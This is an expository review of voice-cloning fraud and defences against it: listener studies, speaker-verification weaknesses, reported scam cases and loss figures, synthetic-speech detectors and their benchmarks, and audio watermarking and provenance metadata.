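In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested a short training course. Thirty Mandarin speakers judged 297 sentences, listened for about 12 minutes to stories labelled "human" or "AI", and then judged 297 new sentences. Scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity. The synthetic voices came from GPT-SoVITS, an open system, which copied three speakers both from a short sample alone and after further training on a longer recording of the speaker.

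| | *d*′ before training | *d*′ after training |
|---|---|---|
| Human speech | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Clones from a short sample | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Clones after further training | 0.27 | 0.34 |

None of the three improvements was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for making several comparisons. With only 30 people, the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit. Before training, the researchers found no difference between the participants' brain responses to human and synthetic speech. Afterwards, the responses differed at around 55, 210 and 455 milliseconds. The participants' brains had apparently begun to register a difference that they couldn't yet use in their answers.

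How readily they answered "AI" did change. This could reflect learning about the sound, but the labels also revealed that two-thirds of the clips were synthetic. Someone who simply becomes more suspicious catches more clones but also rejects more real people.

Training with feedback may work slightly better. An online game run by Müller and Choong gave players the right answer after every clip. Accuracy was 67% in players' first five rounds and 71% among those who had played more than 15 rounds, and it stopped rising after about 20. Some of this increase may have come from weaker players quitting sooner rather than from learning.

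People often rely on poor cues. Many listeners in the study by Barrington and colleagues mentioned breathing and background noise. Background noise had no significant effect on their accuracy, and the researchers advise ignoring it because phone lines are noisy anyway. The most accurate listeners mentioned the speaker's pace more often than the least accurate did.

A longer, less scripted conversation may help people detect a cloned voice more than training in how to listen for one. In a follow-up with 30 listeners and 25 clips, median accuracy was 56.7% for scripted speech, 76.7% for unscripted speech and 83.3% for clips that contained both. The unscripted clips also tended to be longer, so the experiment couldn't separate the effect of length from that of scripting. Barrington and colleagues suggest asking an unexpected caller open-ended questions, but their clones only repeated words that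 a real person had said. They didn't test a fraudster typing or speaking answers through a cloning system, which might give more or less away.

### How a clone passes a voice check

When a customer enrols, speaker verification software stores an embedding of their voice. It accepts a later caller if their embedding is similar enough to the stored one to pass a threshold. The software doesn't check whether the voice is human unless it includes a separate detector for synthetic speech.

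Traditionally, an impostor was another person speaking in their own voice, who usually scored far lower than the customer. A cloning system is designed to produce speech that scores like the customer's. These invented scores show the effect:

| | Scores of five attempts | Accepted at 0.50 | Accepted at 0.72 | Accepted at 0.82 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | 0.62, 0.68, 0.74, 0.79, 0.85 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
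| Ordinary impostor | 0.05, 0.12, 0.20, 0.28, 0.41 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clone | 0.55, 0.63, 0.70, 0.76, 0.81 | 5 | 2 | 0 |

At a threshold of 0.50, the system makes no mistakes with real people but accepts every clone. A threshold of 0.82 stops the clones but also rejects the real customer four times in five. Because the clones' scores overlap so much with the customer's, no threshold can stop the clones and still reliably accept the customer.

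Clones from several recent systems score higher than real recordings for speaker similarity on Seed-TTS-Eval, which suggests that the scores of cloned and real voices do overlap. But the benchmark compares each clone with the recording used to make it, whereas a bank would compare it with a recording from another day.

VIPBench is closer to a bank's situation because each clone was made from a different recording than the one used for comparison. Tang and Groh ran eleven speech models on the same clips people had judged. The four best speaker-recognition models had an equal error rate (EER) of 1.5% to 1.9% on real recordings and 3.0% to 4.6% when the second clip was a clone. In this test, a low EER means the models matched clones to the right people, so at the equal-error threshold they accepted about 95% to 97% of the clones as the person copied, while human listeners accepted 59%.

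These figures don't measure how often an attack on a real bank would succeed. Tang and Groh's EER comes from a threshold suited to clones, while a bank would choose one suited to its customers, which might reject more clones. The audio was also cleaner than a phone call, and a bank can add other checks. But the results show that software that is excellent at telling people apart can be easier to fool than an ordinary listener, so a voice match alone is poor protection for an account.

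The comparison with listeners is also relevant to the similarity scores that TTS developers publish. Chen, Dong and colleagues found almost no link between a verifier's EER and its agreement with listeners, but they tested only real voices. On VIPBench, which includes clones and blends, models trained to recognise speakers agreed with listeners more closely than general speech models did. But the speaker-recognition model that agreed best with listeners also had the highest EER of its group on real recordings, at 12.0%.

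Tang and Groh also used real recordings alone to fit a line that predicts listeners' answers from a model's similarity score. For all eleven models, people answered "same" less often than the line predicted when clones and blends had high scores. People therefore tended to find a high-scoring clone less convincing than a real recording with the same score. Tang and Groh suggest training models on human judgments. A bank could then catch clones that its current software accepts but a person would not, though it would still miss the best clones, which pass both.

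Popular reports often express a clone's likeness to the real voice as a percentage. *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) cites a test by the security company McAfee in which three seconds of speech were enough to make a clone with an 85% "match". This doesn't mean that the clone would fool 85% of people or voice checks. The figure means little unless we know which model produced it and what score a second real recording of the same person would get.

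### Cases on record

In the best-known political case, there is no doubt that the voice was cloned. In January 2024, tens of thousands of Democratic voters received an automated call in which President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. Barrington and colleagues report that Steven Kramer, a political consultant, commissioned the call and that Paul Carpenter, a magician, made the 40-second recording with ElevenLabs for $150. At the time, ElevenLabs offered instant cloning for as little as $5 a month. The authorities fined Kramer $6 million and Lingo Telecom, the company that transmitted the calls, $1 million. Prosecutors also charged Kramer with about two dozen crimes, including voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. A jury acquitted him in June 2025, but the trial was about whether he had broken election law, not whether the voice was synthetic.

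A fraud in Hong Kong the same year combined cloned voices with fake video. According to the police, an employee of the engineering firm Arup paid out HK$200 million, about $25.6 million, after a video call with what appeared to be the company's chief financial officer and other colleagues. Arshad writes that the employee first suspected phishing but stopped worrying because the people on the call looked and sounded familiar. Both their faces and their voices were fake, so it's unclear from this case how much the voices contributed on their own.

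On 5 November 2026, prosecutors in New York announced charges in a much larger alleged scheme, in which three men are accused of taking about $129 million by impersonating chief executives and lawyers. Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026) summarises the prosecutors' statement, which describes calls between 2024 and 2026 that persuaded employees to wire money. According to CBS News' *3 allegedly used AI to steal some $129 million from companies*, the men targeted thousands of companies around the world, and the victims included hospital systems, a bank and a pet food company.

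The statement attributes the imitations to "super intelligence", a term that normally means AI far more capable than people. Bot Mutiny notes that the statement doesn't use the words "artificial intelligence" or name any tool. It also refers to the "voices or images" of the people impersonated, so the $129 million is not a figure for voice cloning alone. Spanish and British police arrested the three men between June and September 2026, and the United States has asked for their extradition. No court has yet tested the evidence about the men's guilt or how they produced the voices.

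Cases involving families usually have even less evidence behind them. Arshad describes a mother in Martinez, California, who answered a call from an unknown number in May 2026. A man said a drug cartel had kidnapped her 37-year-old daughter, then played what sounded like the daughter sobbing and apologising. For five hours the mother followed his instructions, wiring $5,400 to Mexico from several places. When nobody appeared at the agreed meeting point, she rang her daughter, who had been at work all day.

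The deception and the loss are clear, but the cloning is inferred from the mother's certainty that she heard her daughter's voice. Local police were still investigating in October 2026. A clone is plausible, since many people post videos of themselves speaking. But someone else crying over a poor phone line might also convince a terrified parent, especially after the caller has said who it is. The mother's memory can't settle which it was, but calling her daughter would have exposed the fraud in either case.

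### What the loss figures cover

In *AI is making financial scams harder to spot*, Huffman (2026) reports broader national totals. The FBI received more than 22,000 complaints mentioning AI in 2025, with losses of more than $893 million. Investment scams accounted for over $632 million of this, and other complaints for about $261 million.

These totals cover all kinds of AI fraud, including written messages and fake video endorsements, so they don't show how much victims lost to cloned voices. The $261 million probably includes losses from most calls by supposed relatives and managers, but also from frauds in which nobody spoke. Some investment scams also use a celebrity's cloned voice. The average loss of about $40,000 per complaint is a poor guide to the typical case because a few very large losses can raise it a lot.

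Surveys suggest that complaints capture only a small part of the problem. One by Gallup and the Stop Scams Alliance, which Arshad cites, estimates that scammers took about $68 billion from 15 million American adults in 2025. Of the scams that people reported in the survey, 12% involved AI or a deepfake. If the same share applied to the victims, 1.8 million people would have lost money to such scams, about 80 times the number of complaints to the FBI. Their share of the $68 billion may not be 12%, because scams that used AI may have taken more or less than the average scam.

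Both sources depend on what victims believe happened. Their totals miss cases where people never realised that a voice was synthetic and wrongly include cases where people blamed AI for a human impersonator. The listening experiments suggest both mistakes are common, since in the study by Barrington and colleagues, listeners mistook about 39% of cloned voices for real ones and about 33% of real voices for clones.

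## Detecting synthetic speech

When Wang and colleagues presented VALL-E, they suggested building a model to detect whether VALL-E produced a given clip, as a safeguard. They didn't build one, but the task looks feasible. Anyone with access to the generator can make as many examples as they like, using the same voices and words as a set of real recordings, so the two sets differ in little except the traces of synthesis. These examples and any later clips from the same system also pass through the same decoder, EnCodec's.

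Detectors do well when they are tested only on familiar speech generators. *SENTRY* (2026) describes a detector for phone network operators and tests it on such a closed set. The detector's equal error rate (EER) was 1.25% on one collection and 5.05% on another, and it separated two of the generators from real speech without error.

A VALL-E detector would only show whether VALL-E made a clip. Another system might have made it instead, and a fraudster would almost certainly use another system, since VALL-E was only ever a research demonstration. A general detector has to recognise the output of systems that didn't exist when its developers trained it. It also has to accept real speech recorded in noisy kitchens, on cheap microphones or over bad phone lines. The organisers of ImageCLEF 2026, a research competition, imitate the problem of unfamiliar systems by having teams make fakes for one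 another's detectors without saying beforehand which systems they use. *Multi-Backbone Self-Supervised Ensembles for Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026), an entry in that competition, notes that a detector fitted too closely to one family of generators fails on the others.

### From waveform to alarm

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Teffic-Audio*, describe a detector that in July 2026 had the lowest error rate on a public leaderboard. Its design is the usual one:

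1. An encoder turns the waveform into a series of frames with 1,024 numbers each. Its developers had already trained it on large amounts of ordinary speech, so it starts with a detailed model of how speech sounds.
2. A pooling layer decides how much weight each frame deserves, then computes a weighted average and a weighted spread of the numbers across the clip. This gives 2,048 numbers, however long the clip is.
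3. A small classifier turns those into a score *p* between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the clip is synthetic.
4. The software flags the clip if *p* is above a threshold that the user has chosen.

In training, the loss is −ln *p* for a synthetic clip with score *p* and −ln(1 − *p*) for a real one. A real clip with a score of 0.1 gives a loss of 0.11 and one with a score of 0.9 gives 2.30, so confident mistakes are penalized heavily. The encoder's pretraining matters a great deal. When Lin and colleagues used the same data and methods to train AASIST, a small detector without a pretrained encoder, the EER was 15.7% instead of 1.5%.

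The detector's training data matters about as much. Lin and colleagues first trained on a mix of 14 collections of fake speech, which gave an EER of 7.2%. Drawing equally from each generator lowered it to 6.5%, and adding more real speech lowered it to 5.4%. Distorting the training clips with echo, noise, phone codecs and lost data packets helped the most, lowering it to 1.5%. Their model had apparently been relying on cues that are lost in poorer recordings.

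### The traces a codec leaves

A detector of this kind learns its own cues, and it is hard to find out afterwards what they are. One likely source of traces is the decoder that produces the final waveform. EnCodec's decoder has to fill in detail that the tokens leave out, and the result can contain regularities that people don't notice. According to *CodecFake+* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2025), the strength of the traces depends mainly on whether the codec's designers trained it to separate different kinds of information, such as words and voice, and on whether its decoder works with frequencies or directly with the waveform.

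These traces make it easier to create training data for detectors. Codec language models vary widely, but *CodecFake* (2024) points out that they all end with a codec's decoder. Researchers can therefore pass real recordings through a codec and label the output "fake", without running a language model. *Adaptive Compression and Targeted Perturbation* (2026) reports that the CodecFake collection contains more than a million clips and that EnCodec is among the codecs used. A separate collection with nearly the same name, from *The Codecfake Dataset and Countermeasures for the Universally Detection of Deepfake Audio* (2024), applies seven codecs to English and Mandarin speech. Chen, Du and colleagues trained on output from 31 codecs and found that this training helped detect speech from 17 actual generators.

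Results on the seven-codec collection show that detection depends heavily on whether the detector has trained on similar fakes. In *ASVspoof 5*, Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2026) tested a detector that had never trained on codec output. Its EER was between 21.7% and 36.5%, depending on which older fakes it had trained on. Lin and colleagues included the collection's own training set in their training data, and even their simplest detector had an EER of 0.1%.

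The shortcut can mislead detectors because codecs also carry real speech. In *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection*, Abdullah, Khan and Malik (2026) passed real and fake clips through seven neural codecs and kept the original labels. The average EER across seven detectors was 28.7%. Detectors trained on the shortcut data did worst. The EER of one rose from 1.0% on untouched clips to 51.2%, which is no better than chance. Such a detector could classify real speech as fake after a messaging app sends it through a neural codec.

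The damage varies a lot between codecs. These are results for one of the better detectors that had not trained on codec output, on In-the-Wild, a collection of real and fake clips of 58 celebrities and politicians:

| Processing of real and fake clips | EER |
|---|---|
| None | 7.5% |
| MP3, AAC or Opus at 96,000 bits a second | 9.2% |
| MP3, AAC or Opus at 12,000 bits a second | 27.4% |
| Mimi | 13.5% |
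| WavTokenizer | 46.6% |
| Average of seven neural codecs | 25.4% |

Abdullah and colleagues write that neural codecs harm detection far more than conventional compression does. This was true for this detector at high bit rates, but strong conventional compression harmed it just as much as neural codecs did.

An EER doesn't show whether compression made the real clips look fake or hid the traces of synthesis in the fake ones. *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) separates the two effects by compressing only the real clips in one test and only the fake clips in another. The effects were unequal, and the pattern depended on the codec's design as well as its bit rate.

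As a remedy, Abdullah and colleagues also trained a model on each clip in its original and compressed forms, with the same label, and penalised it for representing the two differently. This cut the average EER by more than half, to 12.8%, which is still about one error in eight.

Detecting synthetic speech is hard partly because researchers don't agree on what counts as fake. ASVspoof 5 labels real speech processed with EnCodec "real", while the CodecFake collections label codec-processed speech "fake". Lin and colleagues trained on both conventions at once. Wang, Delgado and colleagues think the definition needs discussion, because software that cleans up noisy speech may leave similar traces. A bank can't determine from codec traces alone whether its customer spoke the words.

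### ASVspoof 5 and the drop on other data

ASVspoof, a series of public competitions in detecting fake speech, began in 2015. For the fifth, the organisers took real speech from almost 2,000 volunteer audiobook readers, who recorded themselves in their own rooms with their own equipment. Fifty-three teams trained their detectors on fakes made with eight methods and tuned them on fakes from eight more. The final test had 138,688 real clips and 542,086 fakes from 16 further methods. Some of the clips were compressed or sent over a simulated phone line. The teams found EnCodec, alone or combined with MP3, the hardest form of compression to handle.

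Older systems were sometimes harder to detect than newer ones. For teams that used only the supplied data, the hardest was MaryTTS, an old design that joins snippets of recorded speech. With pretrained encoders, MaryTTS was one of the easiest to detect, and the hardest was YourTTS, which VALL-E had outperformed in 2023. Deliberately altering the audio makes detectors less accurate.

After the competition, four of the five best teams with pretrained encoders ran the same detectors on other collections, with 3,000 real and 3,000 fake clips from each:

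| Test set | EER, best to worst of the four |
|---|---|
| ASVspoof 5 | 3.3–4.3% |
| ASVspoof 2015 | 10.4–12.3% |
| ASVspoof 2019 | 16.3–26.6% |
| ASVspoof 2021, phone and internet calls | 13.1–25.6% |
| ASVspoof 2021, deepfakes | 10.6–14.9% |
| In-the-Wild | 6.9–14.7% |

The fakes from 2015 are crude by current standards, yet the detectors got at least one clip in ten wrong. Wang, Delgado and colleagues conclude that detectors overfit to the traits of particular datasets. A low error rate on one test is therefore weak evidence of how a detector will perform on another. This holds even when the first test includes generators the detector was not trained on, because the test's real speech and recording conditions still resemble the training data.

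### The best scores of 2026

Dowerah, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025), in *Speech DF Arena*, responded to this problem with a leaderboard that covers 14 test sets. Its main score pools all the clips and applies a single threshold to them. Lin and colleagues list these results for July 2026:

| | All clips, one threshold | Average of 14 sets | ASVspoof 5 | In-the-Wild | ADD 2022, Track 1 (Chinese) |
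|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teffic-Audio | 1.5% | 1.2% | 1.4% | 1.3% | 7.0% |
| Modulate VELMA-2 | 1.6% | 1.1% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 5.1% |
| Resemble Detect-3B Omni | 2.1% | 2.6% | 0.5% | 1.3% | 10.0% |
| Hiya | 2.3% | 2.1% | 0.8% | 0.7% | 12.1% |
| DF Arena 1B, the best open model | 9.5% | 5.9% | 17.3% | 0.9% | 22.2% |
| AASIST | 32.8% | 34.4% | 35.5% | 43.0% | 47.9% |

Detectors have improved greatly on In-the-Wild since *Does Audio Deepfake Detection Generalize?* (2022) introduced it. Error rates on it were then two to ten times higher than detectors' usual ones, and the paper's best model got about a third of the clips wrong. Five of the six systems above now get fewer than 2% wrong. The best ones are proprietary, though, and the best open model makes six times as many errors with a single threshold. Its average error rate is much lower with separate thresholds, so part of its weakness is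 that its scores are not comparable across different material.

The leading systems' scores probably overstate how well they perform. Teffic-Audio was trained partly on the official training data for several of the 14 tests, and outsiders don't know what the commercial systems were trained on. But Lin and colleagues don't list In-the-Wild among their training sets, and their detector did well on that test too.

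The lowest error rate comes from a vendor. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026) reports about one error in 1,300 recordings on ASVspoof 5. It also reports that the detector catches clones sent over WhatsApp or a mobile call as reliably as clean files, but the test used audiobook speech with compression added afterwards, so it is weak evidence about real calls.

Results on newer generators are less reassuring. *AT-ADD* (Xie, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave competitors fake speech from 20 systems to train their detectors, then tested the detectors on fakes from other systems, including CosyVoice 3 and F5-TTS. The real speech came from sources including phones, cars and smart glasses, and the full speech dataset spans 96 languages. The score was macro-F1, which balances missed clips against false alarms and gives real and fake speech equal weight. The organisers' best baseline scored 76.7% and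 the winner 90.7%. Failures were concentrated on particular generators and recording conditions. Competitors could use only the supplied training data, so a company with more data might do better.

Free detectors do especially badly on current clones. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026) reports that nine of 11 downloadable systems were right between 47.6% and 62.9% of the time on a test by the company Podonos. One of the 11 labelled every clip fake. Neural Defend sells a competing product, but the results are consistent with an independent study. *Bona fide Cross Testing Reveals Weak Spot in Audio Deepfake Detection Systems* (2025) found that detectors did well on collections from 2022 or earlier and much worse on most from 2024. Each detector missed over 30% of the fakes from at least one generator.

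Part of that decline occurs because detectors mistake real speech recorded in difficult surroundings for fake speech. *Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize* (2025) therefore pairs each of more than 160 generators with several kinds of real speech and reports the errors for each kind separately. But a test can only include generators that existed when it was compiled. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) points out that the standard collections contain nothing from several systems released in 2024 and 2025.

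### Recordings that people actually shared

For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 56.5 hours of audio in 42 languages that circulated during 2024. Much of it came from TrueMedia.org, a free service where journalists, fact-checkers and later the public could upload suspicious material. They measured detectors by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen fake gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real clip. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

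| | AUC on its original test | AUC on circulating audio | After retraining on part of the new audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| RawNet2 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| P3, with a pretrained encoder | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.92 |

All three detectors had been nearly perfect on ASVspoof 2019 but performed close to chance here. Retraining restored most of the lost performance, so the drop came more from outdated training data than from the detectors' designs. The best commercial detector was right 89% of the time and caught 84% of the fakes.

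The commercial figure may be too high. When Chandra and colleagues couldn't trace a clip to its source, they labelled it fake only if it had audible signs of synthesis and at least two commercial detectors agreed. A fake that the detectors missed could therefore be left out of the test. On the other hand, people tended to submit clips they couldn't judge themselves, which makes the collection harder to classify than ordinary audio. The detectors also date from December 2024. Newer ones are probably better, as the leaderboard suggests, but voice cloning has probably improved too.

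### Phone lines and other languages

Synthetic speech is harder to detect after it passes through phone networks and messaging apps, which discard much of the signal to save bandwidth. AASIST's equal error rate (EER) was 0.8% on ASVspoof 2019 and 11.5% on the 2021 edition, which adds phone and internet transmission. The EER of Teffic-Audio, which was trained on distorted audio, rose from 0.2% to 2.0%, so such training greatly reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

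Detectors trained mostly on English also tend to do worse in other languages. In tests by Chandra and colleagues, retrained detectors were about 7 percentage points less accurate on non-English clips and about 8 points less accurate with background noise. The hardest set for all the leading systems on the leaderboard is Chinese, but the ADD competitions also use low-quality and noisy speech, so language may not be the main reason. Wang, Delgado and colleagues mention adding synthetic English with foreign accents to the training data as one way to narrow the gap.

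### One million calls

Listeners can't reliably identify clones, as Tang and Groh note, so a detector with 5% errors sounds like a great improvement. Suppose it screens a million calls, of which 100 use a cloned voice. It catches 95 of them. It also flags 5% of the 999,900 honest calls, or 49,995. The share of alarms that are right is

95 / (95 + 49,995) = 0.19%

or fewer than 1 in 500. Better detectors help, but less than their error rates suggest:

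| Error rate | Clones caught | Honest calls flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 49,995 | 1 in 527 |
| 1.45%, about the best on the leaderboard | 99 | 14,499 | 1 in 148 |
| 1 in 1,300, as Neural Defend reports | 100 | 769 | 1 in 9 |

The detector could wrongly flag only 95 genuine calls, about one in 10,500, if it is to catch 95 clones and have half of its alarms be correct.

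A detector's alarms are more likely to be correct when it checks only calls that are already suspicious. Of 10,000 calls that ask a bank to send money to a new account, perhaps 500 use a cloned voice. A detector with a 5% error rate would catch 475 of these and wrongly flag 475 genuine calls, so half of its alarms would be correct. Detection is therefore far more useful as a second check on risky requests than as a filter for all calls.

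A user can also move the threshold. The ASVspoof 5 organisers scored detectors by a cost:

cost = *β* × (share of real speech rejected) + (share of fakes accepted)

The weight *β* is the harm of rejecting a real caller times the share of real calls, divided by the harm of accepting a fake times the share of fakes. To minimize the expected harm, the detector should flag a call only if a synthetic voice is at least *β* times as likely as a real one to produce its sound. The competition's value of *β*, about 1.9, fits a case where 5% of calls are fake and accepting a fake does ten times the harm of rejecting a real caller: (1 × 0.95) / (10 × 0.05) = 1.9. If only 100 calls in a million are clones and the harms are the same, *β* is about 1,000. Flagging a call then requires evidence about 500 times as strong as in the competition, and this stricter threshold lets more clones through.

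This only works if the scores are well calibrated. An EER doesn't reveal poor calibration, because testers choose the threshold after seeing the right answers, whereas a bank has to set it beforehand. In ASVspoof 5, the top detector with a pretrained encoder gave scores between 0 and 1, with higher scores for real speech. The preset threshold was −ln 1.9, or about −0.64, so every clip passed as real. Replacing each score *y* with ln(*y*/(1 − *y*)) largely fixed this. For instance, a score of 0.2 becomes −1.39, which is below the threshold. *WeDefense* (2026) reports that a similar adjustment roughly halved one detector's cost, but warns that such corrections often fail when the audio differs from the data used to set them.

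### Calls, banks and evidence

None of the tests above measured a detector on live calls. Most detectors need a complete recording, according to *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models*, but a warning during a call has to come before the victim agrees to pay. *SENTRY* processes audio as it arrives, but it was tested on speech from older generators. Its accuracy for each generator also assumes a threshold chosen for that generator, and an operator can't choose that threshold without knowing which generator the caller is using.

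Checking repeatedly during a call adds false alarms. If a detector scores a five-minute call every four seconds and wrongly flags 1% of real segments, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99⁷⁵, or 53%, assuming independent errors. But errors will cluster because the voice and line stay the same throughout the call. Fewer than 53% of real calls will therefore trigger a false alarm, but some honest callers will trigger one repeatedly.

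Phone networks have the worst base rate because nearly all the calls they carry are genuine. A detector on the handset could check only calls that come from unknown numbers or mention money, and the audio wouldn't have to leave the phone. The detector would have to be small, though. Lin and colleagues cut their model from 590 million parameters to 106 million, and its EER rose from 1.5% to 3.3%, which is still lower than that of every open model on the leaderboard.

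Banks can combine a detector with speaker verification, so that a caller has to sound both like the customer and like a human. ASVspoof 5 had a separate competition for these combined systems, with phone-quality audio. Only just over half of the systems trained on the supplied data beat an ordinary verifier with no detector. Pretrained encoders again gave much better results. Because detectors raise false alarms, when a call is flagged a bank would do better to ring the customer back on a known number than to refuse the call.

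Forensic examiners have time and often a complete file, but they must explain their conclusions, which they cannot do with only a score from a network with hundreds of millions of parameters. *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?* (2026) looks for measurements that an examiner could describe in court. Four statistics of the first formant, the lowest resonance of the vocal tract, gave nearly the same error rate over seven kinds of phone and internet transmission, while a larger set of features was unstable on narrowband phone lines. The paper presents the four statistics as supporting evidence because they are not accurate enough to serve as a detector.

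Examiners who compare voices already report how many times more likely the evidence is under one explanation than under another, and a well-calibrated detector could supply such a ratio. The court would still have to weigh it against the other evidence about the recording. A clip's origin is often more informative than its sound. The analysts who labelled Deepfake-Eval-2024 first looked for each clip's original source and compared the clip with the full recording. Their team leader checked a sample of the audio labels and disagreed with 7.9% of them, mostly over whether there was enough evidence to decide.

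## Watermarks and labels on generated speech

A watermark is an inaudible signal that the company generating the speech adds to the audio. Software designed to find that signal can later use it to recognise where a recording came from. General detectors don't need the company's cooperation, but they depend on whatever traces the generator happens to leave.

*Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking* (San Roman, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) compared its own watermark, AudioSeal, with a detector trained on speech generated by Voicebox. Both methods perfectly distinguished Voicebox's speech from unaltered human recordings. When the researchers first passed the human recordings through a vocoder, the detector's accuracy fell to between 70% and 91%, apparently because it had learned to recognise vocoders. AudioSeal still made no errors.

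### How AudioSeal adds and finds its signal

AudioSeal consists of two neural networks. The embedder reads a waveform *s* and produces a second waveform *δ* of the same length, the watermark. The marked speech is their sum:

*s*ₘ = *s* + *δ*

Adding a watermark of 0.014, −0.011 and 0.016 to three neighbouring samples of 0.300, 0.310 and 0.290 gives marked samples of 0.314, 0.299 and 0.306. In tests by San Roman and colleagues, the watermark was about 26 decibels weaker than the speech, or roughly a twentieth of its amplitude.

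The second network, the watermark detector, estimates for every sample the probability that the watermark is present. The two train together on one-second clips:

1. The embedder produces a watermark for the clip, and the program adds it.
2. The program picks five stretches of a tenth of a second. It restores the original speech with probability 0.4, inserts silence or another recording with probability 0.2 each, and otherwise changes nothing. This teaches the detector to find where a watermark starts and stops.
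3. The program alters the sound, for example with a filter, noise, an echo or MP3 compression. It chooses the alterations that the detector handles worst more often.
4. The detector scores all 16,000 samples, and training adjusts both networks to reduce its errors.

Training also penalises watermarks that people could hear. A loud sound hides a quieter one that occurs at the same time and in the same frequency range, an effect called auditory masking. The program therefore compares the loudness of the watermark with that of the speech in each frequency band and short stretch of time, and penalises the places where the watermark stands out most. Listeners rated marked speech 77.1 out of 100 and the originals 80.5, a difference smaller than the margin of error.

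By default, the software flags a file if the average of its sample scores exceeds 0.5. If someone replaces 2.5 seconds of a ten-second genuine recording with marked speech, even a perfect detector would give the file an average of only 0.25, and the file would pass. The individual scores would still show the 40,000 marked samples, so they are more useful than the average for finding a substituted sentence.

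AudioSeal can also hide a 16-bit identifier, which could represent a model version or a customer. There are 65,536 possible values, but using all of them would be unwise. With 10,000 identifiers in use, San Roman and colleagues traced only 56.4% of marked clips to the right identifier after various alterations, and they attributed 11.8% of the clips they detected to the wrong one. Any 16-bit message has 16 others that differ from it by one bit. If 10,000 identifiers are in use, about 2.4 of those 16 are among them, so one misread bit usually leaves several equally good candidates. With 100 identifiers in use, the average drops to 0.02 of the 16.

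### Marking the tokens

A codec language model can carry a watermark in its choice of tokens. KGW, a method first developed for text, uses a secret key to put a quarter of the codebook on a "green list" and makes the model favour those tokens. Lee, Jeong and Liu (2026), in *Tokens Change, Structure Endures*, tested a version that multiplies the weight of each green token by e², or about 7.4, before the probabilities are rescaled. If the green tokens together had a probability of 25%, they now have

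(0.25 × 7.4) / (0.25 × 7.4 + 0.75) = 71%

A 200-token sample would then contain about 142 green tokens on average, compared with 50 in unmarked speech. The difference is often smaller with real models, because a few tokens have most of the probability.

A text detector reads the same tokens that the model chose, but a speech detector has to encode the waveform again, which changes many of the tokens. In one part of the tests by Lee and colleagues, between 17% and 72% of tokens survived the round trip through Mimi, depending on the codebook. If 40% survive and the rest are green only by chance, the green share drops from 71% to 43%, and every further round trip lowers it again. *Robust Distortion-Free Watermark for Autoregressive Audio Generation Models* (2025) also reports that the watermark is much easier to detect in the original tokens than in the recovered ones.

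Lee and colleagues designed their own watermark, Redwing, around these changes. They counted how often tokens replace each other and gave similar values to those that tend to do so. For each frame, a secret key determines whether the model should favour tokens with high or low values, and the detector checks whether the recovered values follow the key. A token that turns into a similar-sounding one still counts as evidence. After eight round trips through Mimi, the detector found Redwing in 80.7% of clips and KGW in 8.3%.

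Token watermarks need no separate embedder, but the detector has to line up its frames with the original ones. When Lee and colleagues cut clips in half, Redwing's detection rate fell to 2% or 3%, while AudioSeal's stayed between 75% and 83%. Very short clips also contain too few tokens for reliable detection. Of the 31 unprocessed clips in which the detector missed Redwing, 29 lasted four seconds or less. Systems such as VibeVoice have no list of audio tokens to favour, so they need another watermarking method.

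### Signed metadata

C2PA, a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, stores information about an audio file's origin alongside the sound. The software that creates the file records how it made it and computes a hash, a short number that changes if the audio does. It then signs both the record and the hash with a private key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check who signed the file and whether the audio has changed since.

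A C2PA signature is practically impossible to match by chance, so C2PA avoids the false alarms of watermark detectors. The signed statement can also give the date and the software used, which is far more than fits in a 16-bit watermark. But a phone call transmits only sound, so the statement is lost, and recording the speech from a loudspeaker creates a new file without the signature. Many websites also discard metadata when they convert uploads. The two methods work well together because a watermark can carry an identifier that leads to a stored copy of the signed statement.

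### Compression and neural re-encoding

O'Reilly, Pardo and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Audio Watermarks are Shallow*, tested AudioSeal and two other watermarks, WavMark and Timbre, on 200 five-second clips of clean speech. The table gives the share of marked clips detected when 1% of unmarked ones raise a false alarm:

| Processing | AudioSeal | WavMark | Timbre |
|---|---|---|---|
| MP3 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
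| Opus | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| EnCodec | 100% | 0% | 68% |
| DAC, another neural codec | 100% | 0% | 92% |
| Four low-bit-rate speech codecs | 0–1% | 0% | 1–6% |

*A Comprehensive Real-World Assessment of Audio Watermarking Algorithms* (Özer, Choi and colleagues, 2025) found that ordinary compression did no measurable harm to watermarks, while low-bit-rate neural codecs destroyed almost all of them. It explains that watermarks are hidden in details people can't hear, which codecs try to discard. The tests measured how often the whole hidden message was recovered intact, which is stricter than measuring detection. For AudioSeal, the rate under the harsher settings was 92% after MP3, 65% after EnCodec and zero after DAC. Strong reverberation reduced it to 22%, so playing a clip in an echoing room could make the message unreadable.

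The results of O'Reilly and colleagues somewhat overstate how well watermarks can be detected in practice, because they reset the detection threshold for each kind of processing, which someone who receives an unknown recording can't do. *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (2026) gives lower detection rates for AudioSeal after DAC, 91% with nine codebooks and 55% with seven, with no false alarms.

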